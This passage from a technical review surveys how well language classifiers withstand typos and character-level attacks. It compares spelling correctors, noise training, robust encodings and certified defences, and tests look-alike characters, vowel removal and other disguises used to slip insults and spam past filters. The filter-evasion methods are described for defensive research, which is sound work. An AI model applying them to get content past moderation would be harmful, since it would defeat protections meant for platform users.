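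The same study compared kinds of noise for training the correctors. One kind was random edits, and another, more realistic kind combined a table of 109,000 known misspellings with letter errors sampled according to their frequency in a search engine's logs. On about 70,000 misspellings in essays by learners of English, a BERT-based corrector fixed 66.3 per cent when trained on random edits and 77.1 per cent when trained on the realistic mixture. All five correctors in the comparison did better with the realistic mixture, by between 8.9 and 11.8 percentage points.

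The BERT-based corrector also made more unnecessary changes after training on realistic errors. In these essays, 6.8 per cent of words are misspelled. The reported accuracies imply that, per 100 words, the corrector trained on random edits left about 2.3 misspellings and spoiled 0.8 correct words. The one trained on realistic errors left 1.6 misspellings but spoiled 2.3 correct words, so its output contained more wrong words in total even though it corrected more misspellings.

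### Correction or noise training

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, compared the two remedies on several tasks. They used corrected texts by language learners, pupils and web users to estimate how often different errors occur, then generated noise with those frequencies. One set of models was trained on a mixture of clean and noisy text. The other was trained only on clean text, and a separate model corrected the spelling and grammar of its input.

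Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for recognising names, which had little training data, while noise training worked better for Czech-to-English translation, which had a lot. Náplava and colleagues had expected this because a model with few examples has trouble learning the task and the errors together, whereas a large model with plenty of data can learn both and avoid the unnecessary changes a corrector makes. The film reviews fit this pattern, since BERT had only a few thousand of them to train on.

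For translation, they also collected 2,223 sentences with natural errors typed by users of an online translation service, along with manually corrected versions.

| Translation system | BLEU, sentences as typed | BLEU, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on clean and noisy text | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Trained on clean text, with corrector | 44.1 | 50.4 |

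Noise training recovered about half of the 7.6 points lost to errors, and the corrector recovered about a tenth. Both lowered scores on the corrected sentences by half a point or less. In the tests with generated errors, the untreated models scored best when errors were rare. The error rate at which either method began to help varied by task, up to about 5 per cent of words.

### Language models as correctors

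A language model can correct its own input when prompted to. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. Only the instruction was damaged, such as a request to label the sentiment of a text, and the texts were left intact. With character errors in the instruction, the models lost 7.7 per cent of their accuracy on average. Self-correction with a few examples in the prompt reduced the loss to 1.6 per cent.

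As an alternative to self-correction, they used 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean instructions to train a small add-on that made the model's internal vectors similar for both versions. This reduced the loss only to 5.3 per cent. The training worked better than self-correction against attacks that replaced whole words, with a loss of 11.3 per cent compared with 13.0. They apparently tested every defence on the same damaged instructions, so the attacker could not look for errors that self-correction would miss. Pruthi and colleagues' attack was harder to defend against in this respect.

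*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports much worse results when the errors affect the whole prompt. The tasks were school mathematics problems and yes/no questions about a passage, and one word in ten contained an error. The table shows the change in right answers per 100 questions after correction, calculated from the reported results.

| Corrector | Yes/no, keyboard slips | Yes/no, swaps | Mathematics, keyboard slips | Mathematics, swaps |
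|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correcting its own prompt | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors had reduced the number of correct answers by 7 to 21. With only 100 questions per test, most of these changes could be chance, but the drop in the second row is too large for that. Self-correction cut accuracy on the yes/no questions from 73 to 13 per cent because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so many of the rewritten prompts probably no longer produced a yes or no answer.

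An instruction for a classification task is short and predictable, which may be why correction worked so well for Agrawal and colleagues. A mathematics problem, however, contains numbers that appear only once. If a swap turns 48 into 84, no corrector can detect the error, because 84 is just as valid. When a swap hit a number, the models got 77 per cent of previously solved problems wrong, compared with 33 per cent otherwise. A separate detector and corrector restored the original word about two-thirds of the time but never produced a significant gain in accuracy, partly because their wrong corrections replaced visible misspellings with fluent words that hid the error.

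The two remedies can also work together. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *QE-RAG*, studied systems that look up documents before a language model answers a question. They trained the search component on mistyped questions, then gave the documents it found to a language model fine-tuned to correct the question. The documents can supply rare names that the corrector would otherwise change into more familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues report that adding correction to the trained search component improved robustness further.

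## Encodings that merge similar words, and training with guarantees

Pruthi and colleagues had found that a front end protects a classifier better when an attacker's edits can produce fewer distinct outputs from it. Jones and colleagues applied that idea in a front end called RobEn, short for "robust encodings". RobEn replaces each word with a code that similar words and most of their typos share, so most edits leave the classifier's input unchanged. It doesn't try to recover the word the writer meant.

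The attacker can make one swap, deletion, insertion or substitution among the inner letters of every word, whereas Pruthi and colleagues allowed only one or two edits per text.

### Sorting words into clusters

The encoding function $\alpha$ looks up each word of a text separately in a fixed table $\pi$:

$$\alpha(x) = [\pi(x_1), \pi(x_2), \dots, \pi(x_L)]$$

An ordinary classifier, here BERT, then trains on the encoded texts. To build the table, Jones and colleagues sorted 100,000 frequent English words into clusters and used the most frequent word in each cluster as the code for all its words. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word that it could be a typo of. For example, "aet" could be "at" with an extra letter or "abet" with a missing one, so it gets the code of "at". A string that is not a permitted typo of any known word becomes BERT's symbol for a hidden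 word.

If "at" and "abet" have different codes, an attacker can change the code of "abet" by writing "aet". If they share a code, this edit has no effect, but the classifier can no longer tell the two words apart. Stability measures how well the codes resist edits:

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the word's share of ordinary text and $|B_\pi(w)|$ is the number of different codes that an attacker can give it. Fidelity measures how well the codes keep words distinct:

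$$\text{Fid} = -\sum_{w} \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_{c(w)} \rVert^2$$

The vector $v_w$ has a 1 in the word's position and 0 elsewhere, and $\mu_{c(w)}$ is the average of these vectors over the word's cluster, weighted by frequency. A cluster of two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$ lowers fidelity by $2pq/(p+q)$. Suppose "at" occurs 5,000 times per million words, "about" 2,000 times and "abet" once. Merging "at" with "abet" lowers fidelity by about 2 per million, while merging "at" with "about" lowers it by about 2,860. Merging a rare word with a common one therefore lowers fidelity only slightly.

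The simpler of two clustering methods links every pair of words that share a typo and puts each chain of linked words into one cluster. This maximises stability, but it merges "at" with "about", which share no typo, because "abet" links them. Agglomerative clustering avoids many such mergers. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that most increase

$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

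It stops when no merger would increase $\Phi$. Jones and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, the value that gave the highest robust accuracy on film reviews, and used the same clusters for every task.

### Checking every permitted text

The four words of "the movie was miserable" have 78, 182, 78 and 390 permitted forms, including the correct spellings, so the sentence has 431,842,320 possible versions, the product of these numbers. The table encodes each word separately, so a program can find every code that each word can take by looking up only 728 forms, the sum of the numbers. If two of the words can each take two codes and the others only one, the classifier can receive four different inputs. Running BERT on all four shows whether any permitted edit changes its answer.

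With agglomerative clusters, an average of 46 per cent of test texts had a single encoding that no permitted edit could change. The share was 66 per cent for film reviews and 25 per cent for RTE, a task in which the system judges whether one text follows from another. Most texts in both tasks had fewer than nine encodings. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute robust accuracy almost exactly, counting as failures the 0.009 per cent of texts with more than 10,000 encodings.

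### Six tasks under attack

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. The typo corrector is Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser with its neutral fallback.

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | unknown |
| BERT trained with four random copies of each text | 83.1% | 12.2% | unknown |
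| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | unknown |
| RobEn, linked words | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| RobEn, agglomerative clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The attack was weak because it edited one word at a time, kept only the five most promising versions and tried only deletions in longer words. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so RobEn's lead over the corrector is at least 36 points.

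RobEn lowered clean accuracy by ten points on average, and by 4 to 16 points on individual tasks. On RTE its robust accuracy was 49.8 per cent, no better than guessing. It did much better on film reviews, classifying 80.7 per cent correctly under every permitted combination of edits. Pruthi and colleagues' recogniser had reached 75.0 per cent against a single edit, although their BERT classifier was also 3.5 points less accurate on clean reviews.

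Random augmentation gave little protection and lowered accuracy under attack on two of the six tasks. An average film review has roughly $10^{97}$ possible versions, and the attacker needs only one that is harmful. Even if training made harmful versions as rare as one in a million, about $10^{91}$ would remain. The experiment also used the same four copies of each text throughout training, whereas Karpukhin and colleagues drew new errors on every pass, so the result may understate how much random training can help.

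These figures don't measure how well the augmented model handles ordinary typos, because Jones and colleagues did not test any system on random or natural errors. A model with an attack accuracy of 12.2 per cent could still classify most mistyped texts correctly. For text with occasional accidental typos, unmodified BERT may be a better choice than RobEn, since typos would have to lower BERT's accuracy by about ten points before RobEn matched it. RobEn's guarantee also excludes typos such as "doctro", which the table would probably turn into the hidden-word symbol.

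The clusters can be rebuilt for other kinds of error. For words whose inner letters are scrambled, Jones and colleagues used clusters that ignore the order of those letters, as the recogniser's input does. Scrambling therefore doesn't change a word's cluster, and clean and robust accuracy were both 81.4 per cent. A scrambling attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy to 15.7 per cent.

### Interval bounds for keyboard slips

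Certified training instead obtains a guarantee by training the classifier itself so that a calculation can prove an answer correct for a whole set of typos at once. The share of texts with such a proof, called certified accuracy, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a model may withstand every typo in a text even when the calculation cannot prove it.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied this method to text in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They allowed only substitutions, up to three per film review and two per news article, and each letter could be replaced by only one other, a neighbour on the keyboard. Their review classifier has one layer of 100 filters, each five letters wide, followed by averaging and an output layer. The filters contain 75,000 weights, whereas BERT has about 110 million parameters. The news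 classifier has 100 filters, each ten letters wide, and two further layers of 100 units.

The calculation finds a lowest and a highest possible value for every number inside the network. For one typo, it runs the first layer on every version of the text with one substitution and records the range of each output. For up to $\delta$ typos, it multiplies each of these changes to the letter vectors by $\delta$, which produces a region large enough to contain every combination. Later layers receive only the ranges. If a layer's inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs before the activation function lie between

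$$W^{+}l + W^{-}u + b \quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b$$

where $W^{+}$ and $W^{-}$ are the positive and negative parts of its weights. The proof succeeds if the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest.

These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose the right class leads by $2a - b$, and only two texts are possible, one with $a=2$ and $b=3$ and the other with $a=1$ and $b=0$. The lead is 1 or 2, so the answer never changes. But the calculation uses only the separate ranges, with $a$ between 1 and 2 and $b$ between 0 and 3. Those ranges allow $a=1$ with $b=3$, where the lead would be −1, so the proof fails.

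Huang and colleagues therefore trained the network to have narrow ranges. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the loss for the worst scores that the ranges allow:

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat{z}(\delta), y)$$

Here $z$ holds the scores for the clean text, and $\hat{z}(\delta)$ holds the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class. Training starts at $\kappa = 1$, which is the same as ordinary training, and gradually lowers $\kappa$ to 0.25.

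The permitted sets were small enough to check every version, so the true robust accuracy is known for all four kinds of training in the table.

| Training | Reviews: clean | Reviews: HotFlip attack | Reviews: robust | News: clean | News: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 72.0% |
| Typos chosen by HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 81.6% |
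| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% |

After adversarial training, the review classifier was almost as accurate under HotFlip as on clean text, yet for about two-thirds of the reviews it had classified correctly, some permitted combination of typos fooled it. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" made it call a negative review positive, and HotFlip had not found this error. This is strong evidence that a model's accuracy against the attack used in its training can greatly overstate its robustness. The adversarially trained model's accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9 per cent, a figure that Jones and colleagues mistakenly cite as the robust accuracy of certified training on film reviews.

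Training with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on reviews and 1.9 on news. Checking one film review exhaustively took up to 1.4 million runs of the network, while the interval calculation takes the equivalent of two. The bounds are very loose for networks trained without them, and Huang and colleagues expect them to loosen as networks get deeper.

### Searching for some edits and bounding others

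Interval bounds compare texts position by position, so they can't directly handle an insertion or deletion, which shifts every later letter. In *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) combined the bounds with a search for the two most harmful versions of a text that swaps, deletions or insertions can produce. Their method computes interval bounds for keyboard substitutions around each version and trains on the worse result.

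The combined loss could be too high or too low, because a search may miss the worst edit and underestimate the loss, while interval bounds overestimate it. It therefore does not yield a proof of robustness. Zhang and colleagues instead established robustness by testing every permitted version after training.

This check limited the edits they could permit. In film reviews, the attacker could replace one character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard and also make one swap, one deletion or one insertion of a neighbouring key. The network was the same size as in the interval experiments on reviews. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for each kind of additional edit.

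| Training on film reviews | Swap | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0% / 23.0% | 77.0% / 25.8% | 77.0% / 24.4% |
| Random edits | 75.6% / 28.2% | 75.7% / 29.3% | 74.5% / 33.8% |
| Edits chosen by HotFlip | 71.4% / 34.8% | 76.6% / 38.0% | 76.1% / 33.4% |
| Full search with interval bounds | 70.2% / 48.7% | 72.5% / 44.8% | 71.6% / 55.2% |

The combined method was the most robust in all three tests, but its robust accuracy is still low. A program that labelled every review positive would be right about half the time, whatever the attacker did. Swaps preserve a text's length, so Zhang and colleagues could also train with interval bounds alone in the test with swaps. Robust accuracy was similar to the combined method's, at 47.0 per cent, but clean accuracy fell to 58.8 per cent. Searching for the swaps therefore preserved much of the clean accuracy that would have been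 lost with interval bounds alone.

On news articles, the combined method achieved clean accuracies of 86.9 to 87.9 per cent and robust accuracies of 86.2 to 86.8 per cent, using a model with 64 filters and two further layers of 64 units. The attacker could make two edits of each permitted kind, but only in the first 30 or 35 characters of articles up to 300 characters long. An attacker who could edit the whole article would have many more options, so these results provide little evidence of the method's robustness to such attacks.

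### Certificates for any insertion, deletion or substitution

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) proves robustness to any combination of up to $k$ character insertions, deletions and substitutions, anywhere in the text and with any character.

Their method, LipsLev, bounds how far one edit can move the classifier's scores. Let $g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)$ be the lead of the predicted class $y$ over another class $\hat{y}$ for text $S$, and let $G_{y,\hat{y}}$ be the most that one edit can change this lead, known as a Lipschitz constant. The number of edits that the prediction is certain to withstand is at least

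$$k^{\star} = \min_{\hat{y}\neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{g_{y,\hat{y}}(S)}{G_{y,\hat{y}}} \right\rfloor$$

With a lead of 2.6 and a constant of 1, two edits can't change the answer. For a network with one layer of filters $q$ letters wide, the constant is a product of three factors:

$$G_{y,\hat{y}} = \lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert_r \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{q}\lVert K_i\rVert_p \cdot M(E), \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{r}=1$$

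The rightmost factor, $M(E)$, is the largest change that an edit can make to the letter vectors, either by inserting or deleting the longest vector or by replacing one of the two furthest apart with the other. The sum bounds how much the filters amplify this change. It covers all $q$ filter positions because an edited letter passes through each of them as the filter slides along. The remaining factor is the difference between the two classes' output weights. To compare layer outputs of different lengths, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, in which inserting a vector adds its length to the total and replacing one adds the distance between the old and new vectors.

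During training, the method divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, so one edit cannot change a lead by more than 1. The networks have one layer of 100 filters, which are five letters wide for short film reviews and ten for other texts. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried three ways of measuring vector length, and for each collection the table gives the one with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. Testing every possible text gave the true robust accuracy for one edit but took too long for two, so the table shows accuracy under the Charmer attack instead.

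| Texts | Clean | One edit: robust | One edit: certified | Two edits: under Charmer | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (AG News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| Short film reviews | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| Long film reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 31.37% | 59.77% | 5.90% |
| Fake-news detection | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

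For news, the method can certify fewer than two-thirds of the correct answers that withstand any single edit. With two edits, the robust accuracy is between 13.93 and 46.47 per cent. The certified figure comes close to the true robust accuracy only in fake-news detection, where the test used 50 articles. On 1,000 articles, certified accuracy was still 88.93 per cent for one edit and 75.97 per cent for two.

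Covering the wider range of edits also greatly reduces clean accuracy. On a separate set of short reviews, the same small network scored 87.2 per cent without the constraint and 66.6 per cent with it. The unconstrained network had a constant of 129, too large to certify any review. A milder penalty on the constant produced networks that either had almost no certified answers or gave nearly the same answer to every text.

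The main advantage is speed. Certifying a news article took about a hundredth of a second, while testing all its one-edit versions, up to 85,686 of them, took 29 seconds on average.

### Guarantees for larger models

Adding layers lowered both the clean and the certified accuracy of LipsLev's networks. The method also doesn't extend directly to transformers, since their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant and their tokenizers regroup letters after a typo.

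*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, by randomly deleting tokens. The system classifies thousands of shortened copies of a text and returns the most common answer. Two texts that differ in a few tokens often become identical when those tokens are deleted, so their vote shares can't differ much. A large enough lead in the vote therefore guarantees the same answer for all texts that differ by only a few tokens. The guarantee holds at a chosen level of confidence, because the vote shares are estimated from a sample.

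These guarantees count edited tokens instead of edited letters. A typo that turns "boston" from one token into three counts as three token edits (one substitution and two insertions), so a guarantee for three token edits would cover only one such typo.

*AdaptDel* reports much higher accuracy and stronger guarantees than LipsLev. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found the opposite for news when they applied an earlier deletion method to their own small networks. Clean accuracy fell from 74.8 to 48.2 per cent, and certified accuracy for one edit was 4.6 per cent. But those networks had apparently not been trained on texts with deletions, so this is a poor test of how well the method works with a suitable model.

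*CluCERT* (2025) extends certification to large language models, but it counts the positions where tokens differ, and this measure doesn't cover typos that change the number of tokens. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still described LipsLev as a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to language.

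## Attacks of kinds the model was not trained on

The certificates, and most of the training experiments with classifiers, cover kinds of edits that the developer chose in advance. Someone who wants to get an insult or an advertisement past a filter can pick a different kind, such as adding accents to letters or removing vowels.

### Look-alike characters

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, studied disguises such as "!d10t". Their program, VIPER, replaces each character of a text, with a fixed probability, by one of up to 20 characters that resemble it. They defined resemblance in three ways:

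- by image, comparing pictures of the characters 24 pixels wide and high, which sometimes confuses different letters, such as "h" and "b"
- by name, choosing characters whose official Unicode description mentions the same letter, such as "Latin small letter a with grave"
- by hand, giving each letter one fixed accented form, so that "c" always becomes "ĉ"

Six people who tried to restore the original sentences got at least 93 per cent of all characters right, even with 80 per cent of the characters replaced. Three programs that label words with their parts of speech fell below 60 per cent of their normal score when VIPER replaced 40 per cent of the characters. The hand-picked accents lowered the programs' scores about as much as the look-alikes chosen by name, although people found the accents much easier to read.

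Eger and colleagues then replaced 20 per cent of the characters in the training text with look-alikes. They chose the training look-alikes by comparing images of characters, and the test look-alikes by comparing character names. On average, the two methods share only four or five of the 20 look-alikes for each letter, so most of the test characters were new to the model. With half of the test characters replaced, the training raised the score by 12 per cent of its normal value in part-of-speech tagging and 17 per cent in grouping words into phrases. Training on random characters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit doesn't depend on resemblance. Eger and colleagues suggest that the model learns to allow for broken input and rely less on any one word.

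This explanation fits the results on converting spelling to pronunciation, where every letter matters and context can't replace a missing one. Training did not help there against new look-alike characters, but it did help against the hand-picked accents, which could also occur in training.

They also tried giving the model fixed character vectors made from the images, so that a look-alike's vector starts out close to the original letter's. On their own, these vectors slightly lowered the tagging score, but combined with training on look-alikes, they raised the gain from 12 to about 20 per cent. A simple rule that replaced every unusual character with the most similar ordinary one almost completely undid the hand-picked accents but worked less well on look-alikes chosen by name.

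### Ten attacks on RoBERTa

*From Hero to Zéroe* (Eger and Benz, 2020) presents a benchmark of ten attacks, nearly all chosen because people can still read the result. The intruder attack inserts punctuation or spaces into words. The phonetic attack respells words by using one network to convert a word to sounds and another to convert the sounds back to letters. The natural misspellings come from the lists Belinkov and Bisk used.

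Eger and Benz tested RoBERTa on tagging, recognising toxic comments and language inference, which means classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then trained it on damaged text. They call this adversarial training, but the damage was random, so it is noise-augmented training. They trained some models on a single attack and others on a mix of every attack except the one in the test, a design known as leave-one-out.

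The table gives accuracy on language inference with half the words attacked. RoBERTa scored 90.41 per cent on clean text, and guessing would give about 33 per cent. Eger and Benz report no results on this task for models trained only on inner shuffling or only on look-alikes.

| Attack | "attacks" becomes | Trained on clean text | Trained on the nine other attacks | Trained on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
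| Full shuffle | tstkaac | 45.70% | 57.54% | 78.58% |
| Inner shuffle | aacttks | 53.35% | 69.07% | |
| Intruders | at:ta:ck:s | 52.25% | 74.92% | 82.61% |
| Vowels removed | ttcks | 51.62% | 70.98% | 84.70% |
| Last letter cut | attack | 72.87% | 81.97% | 87.52% |
| Words joined | attacksare | 77.53% | 76.92% | 87.54% |
| Keyboard slips | attaxks | 60.21% | 70.69% | 82.98% |
| Natural misspellings | attacs | 65.60% | 73.05% | 85.45% |
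| Phonetic respelling | attaks | 84.75% | 86.27% | 89.40% |
| Look-alikes | attacķṣ | 35.26% | 48.80% | |

Under the look-alike attack, the model trained on clean text did little better than guessing. Phonetic respelling did little harm, partly because the two networks often returned a word unchanged. The attacks also edit different amounts of text. Cutting the last letter makes one edit per word, while the look-alike attack replaces about half of the letters in each word it selects. Eger and Benz found that the loss in performance grows roughly in proportion to the number of edited characters, so the first column of figures partly reflects how much text each attack changed.

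In the eight rows with all three figures, training on the tested attack raised accuracy by 21 points on average, and training on the other nine raised it by 10. Eger and Benz did not train a model on all ten attacks, so there is some doubt about the cause of this gap. The mix left out the tested attack, but it also gave each included attack a much smaller share of the training data than it would have had alone. In Belinkov and Bisk's French experiment, mixing three noises lowered the score on each by only three to four points, so the missing attack is probably the main cause.

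Eger and Benz also report averages over all attacks and three levels of damage, in points relative to the score on clean text:

| Training | Tagging | Inference | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested attack | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The results for toxic comments overstate transfer, because models trained on damaged text also did better on clean comments. They scored 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.93 without that training, where 0.5 is guessing. About three or more of the points in the last column therefore reflect this general improvement rather than resistance to the attacks.

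Spelling correctors can also struggle with kinds of error they were not trained on. *BERT-Defense* (2021) combines edit distance with BERT's predictions of which word fits the context, and needs no training on particular errors. On Zéroe's attacks, it did substantially better than Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, which was trained on simple typos.

### When one edit prepares a model for another

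Eger and Benz sorted the attacks into three groups by how much training on one attack helped with another in tagging: the two shuffles, phonetic respelling on its own, and the attacks that remove, replace or insert characters. The tagging test did not include joining words.

Training on one kind of scrambling sometimes helps a model withstand another kind that keeps the same letters. Belinkov and Bisk's character CNN, trained on full scrambling, handled inner scrambling almost as well. In language inference, training RoBERTa on full scrambling also raised its accuracy on inner scrambling, from 53.35 to 78.82 per cent. In tagging, however, the same training raised accuracy only from 70.53 to 74.23 per cent, while training on inner scrambling raised it to 87.24. RoBERTa reads subword tokens, and two scrambled versions of a word usually split into different ones, so the model has to learn which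 letters each token contains. The inference task has 550,000 training examples and the tagging task only 13,000, which may explain the difference.

Two attacks can also affect the tokenizer in similar ways. Intruders insert characters and look-alikes replace them, but both break words into many short tokens. In language inference, training on intruders alone raised accuracy on look-alikes from 35.26 to 50.95 per cent, slightly more than training on the mix of nine attacks did. In tagging, training on look-alikes prepared the model for intruders better than training on any other single attack when half of the words were damaged. However, training on keyboard slips or removed vowels prepared the tagging model for look-alikes slightly better than training on intruders did.

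Some attacks resemble the others in neither way. Joined words keep all their letters, and Eger and Benz suspect that RoBERTa's tokenizer can often split them again. In language inference, with half the words attacked, training on keyboard slips alone raised accuracy on joined words only from 77.53 to 80.28 per cent, and training on full shuffles lowered it to 68.85. When words were joined most often, the leave-one-out model scored six points below the model trained on clean text. In tagging, every model trained only on other attacks did slightly worse on phonetic respelling than the model without such training.

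In language inference, keyboard slips were the best single kind of error to train on. With half of the words attacked, a model trained only on keyboard slips gained an average of 9.6 points across the other nine attacks, compared with 11.2 for the leave-one-out models on the same nine. Training only on cut last letters slightly lowered the average for other attacks. Variety in the training errors is therefore useful mainly because a developer can't know beforehand which single kind will help against other attacks. The keyboard result might not hold for another task, because keyboard slips were identified as best only after all the attacks had been compared.

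Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens an edit changes. With a tenth of the text damaged, replacing one character changed between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while dropping a whole word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained BERT to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. Adding pairs of clean and character-damaged sentences to the training made the model more robust to character noise but did not help with dropped words. A mixture of character, keyboard and word noise worked just as well against character noise and kept the robustness to dropped words.

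The tokenizer seems to cause much of the damage. After the same noise-free training on sentence meaning, a model that reads single characters kept 70 per cent of its clean score when a tenth of the characters were wrong, against 49 to 55 per cent for three subword models. But the number of changed tokens doesn't explain all of the damage. Dropping words moved the sentence vector about three times as far as altering characters did, even when both changed the same number of tokens. This makes sense because a misspelled word, unlike a missing one, may still be recognisable from its pieces.

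A model can also avoid the tokenizer by reading text as an image, so that replacing a letter with a look-alike changes its input only slightly. The image-reading model in *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) withstood most of Zéroe's attacks better than BERT, and in tagging its advantage was especially large against look-alikes. *MIXAR* (2026) reports that newer models of this kind kept 54 to 83 per cent of their accuracy on clean text at an attack ratio of 0.1, while models with tokenizers kept 26 to 56 per cent.

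### A small dose of misspellings

Even when the right kind of error is in training, a few examples may not be enough. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took language-inference models that failed on a particular challenge and trained them further on a small number of examples of it. They distinguish three outcomes:

1. The model recovers on the challenge and stays accurate on the original test. The original training data probably lacked variety.
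2. Neither score changes much, which suggests a weakness in the model itself.
3. The model gets worse on the original test, which suggests that the challenge data conflict with the original data in some way.

Misspellings such as "ordets" for "orders" led to the second outcome. The extra training closed little of the gap for either of two models, and accuracy on the original sentences did not fall. A version of one model that also read each word's letters did no better, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the weakness is not only in how the model represents words. By contrast, when the challenge was an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true" at the end of a sentence, one of the models needed only 100 examples to recover more than 90 per cent of its lost accuracy.

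The comparison is not quite fair, because the irrelevant phrase is the same every time and misspellings are nearly all different. A hundred examples can teach a model to ignore one phrase but can include only a tiny fraction of possible typos. Eger and Benz's RoBERTa learned to handle keyboard slips in the same kind of task after training on hundreds of thousands of damaged examples. It is a stronger model, so the amount of data may not be the only reason it succeeded, but failure after training on a few examples doesn't prove that a model can't learn from many more.

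### Held-out attacks in 2026

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with toxic comments and nine kinds of disguise, including repeated letters, masked letters ("id\*\*t") and distracting words around the comment. BERT was fine-tuned on one kind at a time. Each detector did well on its own kind and poorly on most of the others, often no better than guessing. The detectors had only 2,584 training examples per kind, so they received far less training than Eger and Benz's. Some of the disguises also have little in common with spelling errors, which gave less reason to expect training on one kind to help with another.

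Training the detector on all nine kinds of attack together gave an average accuracy of 85.9 per cent. When the detector instead learned them one after another, as a company might when new tricks appear, it forgot some of the earlier ones and ended at 78.3 per cent. ContiGuard reduces this forgetting by replaying old examples, and it also uses a language model to suggest what a disguised comment might mean. It reached 86.5 per cent, and did even better on real comments disguised by the people who wrote them, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the milder disguises.

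Transfer looks much better in a test on spam text messages. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained BERT on messages with inserted letters and invisible characters, then tested it on other attacks. The table shows the share of altered spam that BERT caught. The last column divides the gain from training on those two attacks by the gain from training on all nine.

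| Attack | Clean training | Two other attacks in training | All attacks in training | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space inserted | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Letter deleted | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94% |
| Letters swapped | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 92% |
| Letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 66% |

Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over within a class of attacks but much less to letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one. Their evidence is the remaining gap of 19.8 points for foreign letters, compared with at most 2.3 for visible edits. But BERT already caught at least 94 per cent of messages with visible edits, so those gaps could hardly be large. Training on two unrelated attacks closed two-thirds of the gap for foreign letters and only half of it for inserted spaces. The percentages for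 visible edits are also imprecise, because only 300 messages were set aside for the attacks and the difference for spaces is about seven messages. The foreign letters are therefore the best evidence in this test that training on other attacks can help a great deal and still leave a serious weakness. They are also a practical threat, since they arrived intact when Salman and colleagues sent them between real phones.

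*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a billion-parameter code-writing model, each on one of three kinds of character edit. The most robust version solved 16.3 per cent of programming problems with the kind of edit it was trained on, and 17.3 and 18.1 per cent with the other two. Its robustness carried over fully, but it solved so few problems that the test could easily miss a moderate difference between the kinds.

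## Noisy examples or a consistency loss: name recognition with realistic errors

Unlike people who deliberately misspell an insult to disguise it, scanners and hurried typists make errors by accident, in patterns that a developer can measure. These errors can disrupt named entity recognition, the task of finding the people, places and organisations in a text. A program for this task labels every word, and one wrong letter can make it mistake a place for a person. *NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) compared two ways of training such programs on damaged text. Later studies of this and other tasks examined whether the training errors need to resemble those that scanners and people make.

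### Drawing errors from a confusion matrix

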